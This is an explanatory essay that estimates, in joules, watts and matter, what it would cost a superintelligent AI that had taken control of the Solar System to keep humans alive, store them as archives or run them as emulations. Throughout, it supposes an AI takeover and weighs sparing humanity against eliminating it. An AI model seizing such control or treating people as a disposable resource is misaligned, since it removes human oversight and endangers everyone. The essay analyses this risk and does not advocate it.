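# What It Would Cost to Keep Humans Alive, Store Them, or Run Them as Emulations

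## What is being compared, and in what units

A superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, might one day hold more power than the humans who built it. It could then let people go on living, store a record from which to rebuild them later, or run them as computer models of their brains. Each option would use energy, matter and time that the AI could spend on something else. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen to people after an AI took control, and much of the disagreement is about whether sparing them would take only a small amount of these resources.

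Suppose a powerful AI controls the Solar System and must decide what to do with about eight billion people. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates the power that human bodies need. At about 100 watts each, eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly 4% of the energy humanity uses now and a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. This is only a first estimate, because people need more than the energy their bodies burn, and because the AI could keep them in forms without bodies.

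### Living people, archives and emulations

A successor is an agent or civilisation, usually an AI, that is far more capable than humanity and controls most of the resources. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), an open letter to future AIs, uses the word more narrowly, for human-made intelligences that would seek to replace people. The broader definition leaves the successor's intentions open, which suits this comparison because a habitat needs the same amount of steel whether or not its builder cares about the occupants.

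The living population consists of biological humans, who need food, air, warmth and space. The successor could leave the Earth and its sunlight alone, and people would go on supplying themselves. It could instead take the Earth for other purposes and house people in shelters or space habitats, where machinery would replace the biosphere.

A dormant archive is stored information or tissue from which someone might later rebuild people, with nothing running in the meantime. The smallest archive would hold genomes and frozen cells, which might be enough to grow new humans but not to restore anyone's memories. A much larger one would hold brains, either as preserved tissue or as digital scans. A detailed enough scan yields a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them.

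An emulation is a running computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. The successor could run emulations on computers like today's, or build machines near the physical limits of computing, which might need far less power per emulated person.

The words "internal causal workings" exclude some cheap imitations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sharply between emulation and simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation matches them by going through the same internal steps. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions,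 it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A successor could run diary-trained imitations of everyone for a tiny fraction of what emulations would cost, but they wouldn't count as emulations.

The price of an emulation also depends on the "chosen level of detail". A model that treats each neuron as a single point takes much less computing than one that follows the neuron's branches or its molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that we don't yet know which level a faithful emulation needs.

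Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) roughly ranks some of these options by cost. He expects preserving the Earth to cost more than keeping people physically alive, which he expects to cost more than keeping them only as "uploads", a common word for emulations. He calls the notes low-effort, and he does not derive the ranking or include archives in it.

### Why not dollars

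People would normally compare such options by their price in dollars. Prices are informative because many owners trade with one another, so the price of a tonne of steel reflects what other buyers would have paid for it. A successor that owns all the steel has nobody to buy it from, so its steel would have no such price.

Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, the letter on which Chakrabarti based his own, suggest that a successor might want to keep markets going because it could meet other powerful agents and want to trade with them. A rejoinder, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve Humanity*, replies that "You don't need money if nobody will trade with you" and adds that an AI pays its drones no wages. If the successor did find trading partners, prices would return, but they would reflect what those partners wanted,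 and there is no reason to expect them to resemble dollar prices.

Even present-day dollar figures need care. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first connectome, of a millimetre-long worm, and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The cost fell partly because software took over human labour. Any wages still included in the $100 reflect the human labour market and show very little about what a successor would give up.

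The opportunity cost to a successor is whatever else it could have done with the same resources. The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book weighs human survival against "every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts". For a successor that wanted computation, the opportunity cost of a person would be the computation that person's share of the power could have supported. A successor that wanted to reach other stars would measure the opportunity cost in probes.

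The comparison should also include time. Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would burden the successor mainly by delaying it, because it would have to build its industry around them. He guesses that this would slow its expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Delay matters because the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies pass out of reach while the successor waits.

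### Joules, watts, bytes and FLOP/s

Opportunity costs should be measured in physical units. A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate, one joule per second. An incandescent light bulb uses 40 to 100 watts and a microwave oven about 1,000, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. The difference between the two units matters when an option may last for centuries, because the joules add up even if the wattage stays the same. A 100-watt bulb uses about 3.2 billion joules for each year it stays on.

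A byte is a unit of data that holds about one letter of plain English text, so a long novel takes roughly a million bytes. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes (a one followed by twelve zeros) and a zettabyte is 10^21. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of one human brain, detailed enough to show the individual connections between neurons, would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. That is as much data as at least two million billion long novels.

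FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and measures computing speed. One operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.27, and a good phone does on the order of a trillion every second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10^14 FLOP/s. A single modern AI chip can supply that speed but has too little memory to hold the model. Such figures assume the emulation runs in real time, meaning one second of emulated experience takes one second of clock time. A successor that ran its emulations at a tenth of that speed would need about a tenth of the FLOP/s.

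Dividing the emulation's FLOP/s by the number of operations the machine performs per joule gives the power required in watts. Bytes are harder to convert into watts, because some storage media draw power all the time and others can be kept in the cold without drawing any. All storage media have mass, however, so the comparison has to count kilograms as well as joules.

### One formula for all the options

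The costs fall at different moments. Set-up cost is what the successor spends once to bring an option into being, for instance by scanning a brain or building a habitat. Upkeep is what the option consumes for as long as the successor maintains it. Revival cost is what it takes to turn an archive back into living or running people. Together they give:

total cost = set-up + upkeep × time + (chance of revival × revival cost)

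Set-up and revival are measured in joules, upkeep in watts and time in seconds, so the total is in joules. An untouched Earth needs almost no set-up, so upkeep makes up nearly all of its total. Emulations have a large set-up term because the brains must first be scanned, and they need upkeep for as long as they run. Only archives have a revival term.

The formula gives us a way to approach a question that the open letters leave unanswered. Miller and colleagues ask the AI whether it is sure that preserving humanity would cost more than eliminating people and resurrecting them later. Chakrabarti asks the same about the whole biosphere. The rejoinder rightly objects that the letter presents no mathematics, and doubts that resurrection would cost more, given how much eight billion people consume.

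Take people who are already alive, so that keeping them needs no set-up. An archive then works out cheaper once

set-up + (chance of revival × revival cost) < (living upkeep − archive upkeep) × time

As an invented example, suppose scanning one person takes 10^12 joules, reviving that person takes another 10^12, the chance of revival is one in ten, and the archive needs no power. The left side is then 1.1 × 10^12 joules. A living person at 100 watts takes about 350 years to use that much, so over any shorter period the successor would save energy by leaving the person alive. If revival were certain, the break-even point would be about 630 years. Changing the upkeep figure alone can also change which option uses less energy. If the chance of revival were still one in ten but the living person needed 10,000 watts once food and air were included, the break-even point would be three and a half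 years.

The chance of revival depends largely on the successor's plans. An archive that nobody will ever open costs only its set-up and storage, so archives look cheapest to a successor that does not intend to revive anyone. A low total for an archive may reflect that intention more than efficient storage.

The number of people in the formula is also a choice. One proposal in the rejoinder is to keep a few thousand humans, on the grounds that conserving the three-toed sloth does not require a billion sloths. This would cut upkeep more than a millionfold and preserve the species, but it would abandon nearly every person now alive. Its cost therefore belongs in a separate comparison from the cost of keeping eight billion.

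### Three energy budgets

A number of joules is large or small only beside what the successor has to spend. Three budgets cover most of the range.

The smallest is humanity's present energy use. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Averaged over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is 19 terawatts, or roughly 20. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* gives the year's growth as 8 exajoules, or 1.3%, which also implies a total a little above 600. Energy use per person is about 2,400 watts, roughly what two or three microwave ovens would use running day and night.

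Next is the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The International Astronomical Union's standard values, in IAU's *Resolution B3* (2015), are 1,361 watts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun and 6,378 kilometres for the Earth's radius at the equator. The planet blocks as much light as a flat disc of that radius would, so the total is

π × (6.378 × 10^6 m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 W

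The solar power reaching Earth is about 9,000 times what humanity uses. Around 31% of it reflects straight back into space, according to BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun*. The rest warms the planet and powers photosynthesis.

The largest budget is the Sun's total output, which the IAU sets at 3.828 × 10^26 watts. The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of it. (The companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the same fraction, but the percentage beside it is a hundred times too high.) To collect most of the Sun's output, the successor would need a Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors orbiting the Sun.

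| Cost | Share of present human energy use | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 GW, the bodily needs of eight billion people | 4% | 1 part in 220,000 | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| 20 TW, everything humanity uses now | all of it | 1 part in 9,000 | 1 part in 20 trillion |
| 1.7 × 10^17 W, all the sunlight reaching Earth | 9,000 times over | all of it | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

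Which column applies depends on when the successor decides. An AI that had just taken control would have power stations and some solar panels, and supplying these people would take 4% of the world's energy, which is a large share. With a finished Dyson swarm, the same AI could supply them with a negligible fraction of its energy. The last column is relevant only to people who survive until the swarm exists.

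A successor spread over many stars would have still more power. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, and if each were as bright as the Sun, their combined output would be about 4 × 10^37 watts, though most are dimmer. Greenblatt is considering resources on this scale or larger when he guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of everything the successor could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as emulations would take perhaps a trillionth.

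A share of energy can be a poor guide to shares of other resources. By the IAU's constants, the Earth's mass is 1/333,000 of the Sun's, a fraction several thousand times larger than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. A successor short of matter would therefore give up proportionally more by leaving the Earth alone than one short of energy.

The absolute amount also stays the same however small the share becomes. Eight hundred gigawatts is 25 exajoules a year in every column of the table, and it would run the same machines. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy. Whether a successor would give more weight to the share or the absolute amount depends on its goals, which we can't determine by converting units.

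## Leaving the Earth as it is

The fullest way to keep humanity is to leave the whole planet alone, including its oceans, climate and wild animals. The successor has almost nothing to build, but it gives up some sunlight, the planet's rock and metal, and the Earth as a site for very hot industry, and it may also lose time.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

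πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With R = 6.378 × 10^6 metres and d = 1.496 × 10^11 metres, this comes to 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the same fraction in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* and compares it to $77 out of a billionaire's fortune.

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 21 megawatts for each of its eight billion people. That is some 200,000 times what a human body uses, and as much as nearly 9,000 people now use for heating, transport and industry. Most of it falls on sea, desert, forest and cloud, far from anybody. If the only aim is to keep people alive, leaving the Earth untouched is a very inefficient use of sunlight.

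### Heat from industry on the ground

Long before it had a Dyson swarm, the successor would be running factories and computers on the Earth, and nearly all the energy they used would end up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much of this heat a living planet can take. A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If industry adds Q watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, the warming ΔT is given by

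ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the Earth's present average surface temperature, 288 kelvins (15°C), S is the intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.

Today Q is 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7. By this formula, industry could use about 1.7 × 10^15 watts, 85 times what humanity uses now, before its heat warmed the planet by 1 kelvin. Balbi and Lingam take 6 kelvins of warming as the point where biodiversity might collapse worldwide, which would require about 10^16 watts, or 500 times present use. At 42 kelvins of warming, or roughly 9 × 10^16 watts, the planet would begin losing its water to space. These limits are probably too high, because the formula leaves out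 atmospheric changes that would add to the warming.

Solar panels on the ground would heat the Earth less per watt, since they mostly use light that would have warmed it anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected, and for perfectly black panels it is about 30% of the power collected. But to reach even the 6-kelvin limit, perfect panels would have to cover a fifth of the planet, an area equal to about two-thirds of its land, so wild nature would run out of room before it overheated.

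How soon the limit matters depends on how fast energy use grows. A 500-fold increase is nine doublings, which would take almost 500 years at last year's growth rate of 1.3%. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated industry, tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. If energy use kept pace, it would grow 500-fold in nine years. The economist Wim Naudé puts the thermodynamic limit to growth less than 400 years away, or about 26 years after the invention of a superintelligence.

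Losing this heat allowance would hardly matter to a successor with a finished swarm, since 10^16 watts is one part in 37 billion of the Sun's output, but it would matter a great deal early on. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that an AI would start on a planet with vast oceans it could boil off as coolant. Boiling them away completely would absorb about 3.5 × 10^27 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in nine seconds, but industry running at 10^17 watts would take more than a thousand years to produce it as waste heat. A successor that left the oceans alone would therefore have to move its heavy industry into space sooner than it might like.

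### A gap in a moving swarm

Once in space, the successor can start collecting the Sun's light directly. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose taking Mercury apart and turning half of it into mirrors that orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Together, the finished mirrors would have the same area as a full sphere at that distance, so hardly any direct sunlight would reach the Earth unless the successor left a gap.

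The gap has to stay in line with the Earth, but objects nearer the Sun orbit faster. At Mercury's distance, they take 88 days to circle it, so a gap among ordinary orbiting collectors would drift out of line with the Earth and not return for 116 days.

One remedy is to keep a complete ring of the swarm clear in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point of light, this ring would cover R/d of the sphere, or 4.3 × 10^-5, which is 4d/R (roughly 100,000) times the momentary gap.

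The real figure is higher, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth. People would see only a narrow slit of the Sun through a ring that thin, with less than 1% of its normal light. To show them the whole disc, the ring would have to be about 170 times wider and cover 0.7% of the sphere. Free-orbiting collectors would also have to pass through the ring, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice per circuit. They would have to let light through while they crossed, for instance by turning edge-on.

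Collectors that can turn edge-on could do so only when they pass between the Sun and the Earth. Each crossing would take a collector out of service for a few hours at most, and the swarm would lose about 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output. Only one part in 30,000 of the light passing through this smaller hole would hit the Earth, so collectors farther out could catch most of the rest.

Collectors would need to manoeuvre anyway to avoid colliding. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article on the astronomer Brian Lacki's study of swarms, puts the typical time before unguided collectors collide at roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the sphere they cover. For a nearly complete swarm at Mercury's distance, that is about three months. The successor would already be steering every collector, so the extra turns needed to let sunlight reach Earth would add little work. An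 untouched Earth would still need some upkeep, because its daylight would depend on the successor continuing to run the swarm properly.

Very light collectors could avoid the problem by keeping pace with the Earth. At Mercury's distance, sunlight would push on a perfectly reflecting foil of about 1.6 grams per square metre hard enough to cancel 94% of the Sun's gravity, which would let the foil circle the Sun once a year. The mirrors in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation average 3.9 kilograms per square metre, and even the thinnest iron film they consider would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, so this would take a different and more delicate design.

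Another option is to close the swarm completely and light the Earth some other way. A forum post, *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, relays the suggestion that an AI nice enough to leave the Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Suppose the swarm turned a third of its light into electricity, and lamps near the Earth turned half of that electricity back into light. Replacing all the Earth's sunlight would then use about 10^18 watts of the Sun's output, or one part in 370 million.

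| How the Earth gets its light | Share of the Sun's output used or lost |
|---|---|
| Only the light that lands on the Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Lamps powered by a closed swarm | 3 × 10^-9 |
| Collectors turn edge-on when the Earth is behind them | 1.4 × 10^-5 |
| A permanently clear ring, treating the Sun as a point | 4.3 × 10^-5 |
| A permanently clear ring that shows the whole Sun | 7 × 10^-3 |

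The figures in the table differ by a factor of up to 16 million, although the Earth gets its normal daylight in every row but the fourth. The one-in-2.2-billion figure is the minimum the successor would have to give up, and a clumsy design would require far more.

### The swarm's own heat

Waste heat from the collectors would also warm the Earth. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power and the rest leaves the swarm as infrared. If the infrared spread out evenly, about 900 watts per square metre would reach the Earth on top of the normal sunlight coming through the gap. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which assumes all the extra heat reaches the ground, then gives a warming of about 50 kelvins. If the atmosphere stopped most of that heat on the way down, the warming might be nearer 35 kelvins, which people still could not live with.

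To hold the warming below 1 kelvin, the successor could let only about 1.5% of this infrared reach the Earth. A shade would have to be large, because the swarm would fill a disc about 45 degrees across in the Earth's sky. The successor could instead cool the collectors through flat radiators kept edge-on to the Earth, since a flat plate gives off very little heat along its edge. This need not take much energy, but it would constrain the design of every collector with a line of sight to the Earth.

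The swarm could instead go outside the Earth's orbit, where it would not block the Sun. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studies a swarm of solar panels and concludes that life on Earth could survive only if the structure lay beyond the Earth. The panels would still warm the planet. According to pv magazine's account of the study, a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would run at around 400 kelvins, hotter than boiling water. Peters therefore considers a partial swarm at 2.13 times that distance, covering 22% of a sphere of that radius. It would convert 4% of the Sun's output to electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 kelvins.

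Protecting the Earth this way would sacrifice a lot of power. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would deliver about 33% of the Sun's output as useful power, so a successor that built Peters's instead would give up 29% of the Sun's output, more than 600 million times the light that falls on the Earth. Some of that loss is due to the supply of silicon, which also limits Peters's design. The Earth's climate would still change, since 3 kelvins is about as much warming as people are now on course to cause.

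### The planet as raw material

The Earth's share of the matter available to the successor depends on what the successor can mine. The planet's mass is 6 × 10^24 kilograms, which is three millionths of the Sun's mass, or about 750 billion tonnes per person. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about what an advanced AI would do with the Solar System, argues that it would turn at least half of the Sun into machines, because the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A successor able to do that would have little use for the Earth's matter.

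A successor that could work only with solid planets, however, would give up half of the rock and metal it could most easily use if it left the Earth alone. Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars together have a mass of about 1.2 × 10^25 kilograms, and the Earth makes up half of it. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, but it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for mirrors.

It might not need that half for a long time. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors use half of Mercury, which has only an eighteenth of the Earth's mass. Peters's swarm needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, more than Mercury could supply, but Venus is uninhabited and nearly as massive as the Earth. The Earth also has the strongest gravity of the four. Lifting a kilogram off it for good takes about 63 million joules, against 9 million on Mercury, so a successor trying to save energy would mine the Earth last,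 except at the beginning, when the Earth has the only mines and factories in the Solar System.

### The cost of delay

Greenblatt guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would delay the successor by less than a month. We can convert that delay into a share of resources using *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), which calculates how much of the universe something leaving the Earth today could ever affect. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light sent out now will never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. The radius shrinks by about one light-year per year, so each year of delay puts around one part in 5 billion of the volume, or about three galaxies, out of reach.

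A month's delay would therefore lose one part in 60 billion of everything reachable, or about a quarter of a galaxy, and a year's delay would lose one part in 5 billion. By Ord's figures, Greenblatt's rough ceiling of a billionth for preserving the whole Earth would allow a delay of about five years.

Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies give off about 4 × 10^46 watts, so in absolute terms one second of delay loses the output of more than 600 Suns. Leaving the Earth its sunlight loses less energy than a trillionth of a second of delay. A successor that wanted to reach as many galaxies as possible should hardly care about the hole in its swarm unless the lost power delayed its departure. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the swarm could launch 30-gram self-copying machines towards every galaxy in reach within six hours. Even the wasteful 0.7% ring would add less than three minutes.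 If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches could take 11,400 years, and the ring would add about 80 more.

Sparing the Earth would barely slow the construction of the swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit. They assume that a tenth of the power goes into lifting material and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. At those rates, a square metre of collector supplies enough power in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 more. The process takes Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The Earth supplies only the first machines, and its sky would stay bright until near the end of construction.

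A successor in more of a hurry would want to begin with as much industry as it could, and on the Earth it would have to leave room for people. If industry doubles every T years, and sparing the Earth takes away a fraction f of the successor's early capacity, the delay is

T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Losing 10% of early capacity would set industry back 55 days if it doubled every year, and about five days if it doubled every month. With yearly doublings, keeping the delay under a month would require losing less than 6% of early capacity. A loss that small seems plausible for keeping people in shelters, but a successor that also had to keep the climate steady might lose more.

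Nobody knows the doubling time well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost no one has worked out how long AIs would take to build a Dyson swarm, and mentions one analysis, by Damon Binder, in which a solar industry with plenty of robot labour doubles within weeks. At the slow end, *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes a swarm around Mars that would take up to fifty years to match the world's 2019 power use.

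Ord's figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. He says this is not settled, and if the acceleration faded, waiting would put less matter out of reach. If the successor's ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships near light speed, but a year's delay would still put about the same proportion of it out of reach. Ord also points out that a year's wait would make up for the loss if it made the ships faster by one part in 5 billion.

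All this assumes a patient successor. One that valued next year 10% less than this year would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.8%, which is 500 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt excludes from his argument AIs to which a month is worth much more than one part in a million, and an annual discount rate of about 0.001% is enough to make a month worth one part in a million. He also excludes AIs that make mistakes or never get round to very small priorities, and races between several AIs that cannot coordinate. If the racing AIs' industries doubled every month, one that paused for a month to spare the Earth would end up with half as much industry as its rivals.

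## Housing living people without the natural Earth

A successor that wanted the Earth's rock or sunlight for itself could still keep people alive in sealed underground shelters or in space habitats. It would have to supply everything the biosphere now provides, and producing food would use by far the most power.

The estimate of 100 watts per body is about right. A typical diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies 102 watts, and the crews in one year-long sealed experiment used between 91 and 102 watts each. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's essay on sunlight that the resulting 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep everyone's "living flesh" going, if something wanted to. But that figure covers only the energy in the food people eat, and producing the food indoors takes 5 to 100 times as much energy.

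### From lamp to food

Vertical farms grow plants indoors in stacked layers under lamps. *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025) defines their efficiency as the energy in the edible crop divided by the electricity the farm buys. One commercial farm used 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of lettuce, which contains about 0.1 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so its efficiency was 1%. Efficiency ranged from 0.4% to 1.9% across 19 studies, and Lovat and colleagues take 1% to 2% as current best practice. At those rates, producing 100 watts of food requires 5,000 to 10,000 watts of electricity.

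Energy is lost at each stage. The lamps turn only about half of their electricity into light. The leaves reflect some of that light or let it through, and at least two-thirds of the energy that reaches the plant's photosynthetic machinery is not stored in carbohydrate. The plant then burns part of its sugar, and much of the rest goes into roots and stalks, so only about half of a wheat plant is edible. Lovat and colleagues estimate that at most roughly 10% of the light energy can become food, if the lamps give off only wavelengths that plants can use and extra carbon dioxide suppresses one of the wasteful reactions. With lamps that are 50% efficient, the limit is 5% of the electricity, so feeding one person takes at least 2,000 watts. Genetic engineering might raise the plants' efficiency limit.

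In space, mirrors could shine sunlight directly onto crops. Ordinary crops in full sunlight can store at most about 4% of its energy as food. If solar panels instead turned a third of the sunlight into electricity for lamps, crops growing at their maximum efficiency would store about 1.7% of the original energy. Using sunlight directly therefore needs less than half the collecting area. However, about half of sunlight falls outside the wavelengths plants use, and this light would heat the farm unless the mirrors filtered it out.

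Indoor farms need little room. An average wheat field yields 1,390 kilocalories per square metre a year, so feeding one person takes about 550 square metres. The most varied farm in *Space Farm Electrical Requirements*, a design for a 100-person settlement, would need 164 square metres per person. Stacking the crops saves much more land. *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* (2020) estimates that indoor wheat could yield several hundred times as much as a field of the same area, but it would use a lot of energy.

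A successor could save most of the power by making food without plants. In *Food production in space from CO2 using microbial electrosynthesis*, Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues consider bacteria that live on an electrode and use its current to make acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from carbon dioxide and water. They expect 19.8% of the electricity to end up as food energy, after counting the power needed to capture the carbon dioxide and purify the acid. Five astronauts, each eating a generous 2,820 kilocalories a day, would need 3,450 watts in total, or about 500 watts for each 100 watts of food. The estimate rests on laboratory results and assumes that acetic acid supplies all the calories, although nobody could live on it alone.

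Bacteria that feed on hydrogen make more nutritious food. *Efficient alternative food systems for earth and space* gives an efficiency of 18% for turning electricity into these bacteria, against 4% for microscopic algae under lamps. Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, explain that the bacteria contain a lot of nucleic acid, which limits how much people can safely eat because the body breaks it down into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout. Their method of removing it leaves only protein and discards nearly half the energy. They estimate efficiencies of 70% for splitting water to make hydrogen, 32% for growth and about 55% for purification. Pumps, cooling and other supporting equipment also take 17% to 36% of the electricity. Overall efficiency is therefore 8% to 10%, so 100 watts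 of protein would take 1,000 to 1,300 watts of electricity. People also need fats and carbohydrates, and a successor would presumably find a way to purify the food without throwing them away.

### Air, water and heat

Oxygen comes almost free with the food. The reaction that makes acetic acid is

2CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₃COOH + 2O₂

Making the acid releases exactly as much oxygen as the eater will use to burn it, because the body runs the same reaction backwards. Crops keep the same balance if something also burns or digests the straw. If the straw piles up, its carbon doesn't return to the air and the crops run short of carbon dioxide.

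Crops also purify water by drawing it up through their roots and releasing it as clean vapour. In the year-long experiment at Lunar Palace 1, a sealed facility in Beijing, they released 724 litres a day for a crew of four. Evaporating that much water takes about 20 kilowatts, or 5 kilowatts per crew member, and most of that power must have come from the lamps. The farm supplied 73% of the crew's food by dry weight, so a full diet would have taken around 7 kilowatts per person, which is within the range implied by Lovat and colleagues' figures.

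All this power ends up as heat, which the habitat has to get rid of. At 27°C, an ideal radiator in space gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each face. If each person's upkeep took 10 kilowatts, each would need 11 square metres of panel, and eight billion people would need about 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal. Cooling requires about 65 kilograms of equipment per kilowatt, or 650 kilograms per person, by the conversion factors that Alvarado and colleagues use for a Moon mission.

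A shelter would be harder to cool on an Earth that the successor had allowed to overheat, because heat does not flow by itself from a cool room to hotter surroundings. Keeping the rooms at 22°C when the outside was at 100°C would increase the shelter's power use by at least 26%, and with real heat pumps the increase might be twice as large.

### A realistic figure per person

People also need homes, clothes, hospitals and schools. *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, estimates the least energy needed to give everyone in 2050 a decent life with the most efficient technology. This includes 15 square metres of floor per person, 50 litres of water per person a day and one laptop per household. The total is 15.3 billion joules per person a year, or 485 watts. With more generous living standards and less advanced technology, it rises to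 about 1,270 watts.

*How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) uses an updated version of the same model, which gives 466 watts per person with the most efficient technology and 681 watts with today's widely used best practice. The average person now uses 2,400 watts. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* finds that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials that decent living for everyone would require.

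None of these studies includes sunlight in its energy total. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count the energy used to produce and transport food, but not the energy in the food itself, which comes from the Sun. Indoors, the successor would have to supply that energy too, plus whatever is lost in turning electricity into food. The table adds 500 watts for decent living to the electricity for each kind of food.

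| Source of food | Electricity per person | Total for eight billion | Compared with present energy use | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs only, with no losses | 0.1 kW | 0.8 TW | 4% | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| Acetic acid from bacteria | 1 kW | 8 TW | 40% | 1 part in 48 trillion |
| Crops at their biological ceiling | 2.5 kW | 20 TW | about the same | 1 part in 19 trillion |
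| Vertical farms at 2% | 5.5 kW | 44 TW | 2.2 times | 1 part in 9 trillion |
| Vertical farms at 1% | 10.5 kW | 84 TW | 4.2 times | 1 part in 5 trillion |

With today's methods, then, a realistic figure is 5 to 10 kilowatts per person, 50 to 100 times the body's own needs. A successor with good microbial food might get it down to 1 or 2 kilowatts. (If its swarm turned a third of the sunlight into electricity, the shares in the last column would triple.)

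Timing matters more here than any single piece of equipment. An AI that had just taken over the world's power stations could not feed eight billion people with crops grown under lamps, because the lamps would need more energy than the whole world uses. It would have to leave the fields and the climate alone until it had built much more capacity or learned to make microbial food on a very large scale. With a finished swarm, even the most wasteful option in the table would use a negligible share of the energy, and it would take several hundred times less sunlight than an intact Earth.

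### What sealed habitats have achieved

No crew has yet lived for long on only what its habitat produced. The table lists the main attempts. Food is measured by dry weight, except at Biosphere 2, where the figure is a share of the diet.

| Facility | Crew | Length of run | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia | 3 | 90 days | 48% |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 | 2 years | about 80% |
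| CEEF, Japan | 2 | 28 days | 92–95% |
| Chinese astronaut centre | 4 | 180 days | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 3 | 105 days | 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 4 | 370 days | 73% |

BIOS-3 was a Soviet steel chamber whose plants and algae supplied nearly all the crew's oxygen, and its longest run lasted 180 days. Biosphere 2 was far bigger, with greenhouses covering 1.27 hectares that included a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Its crew lost weight, but the air caused more trouble than the food. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, while the concrete walls absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off. Over 16 months the oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in.

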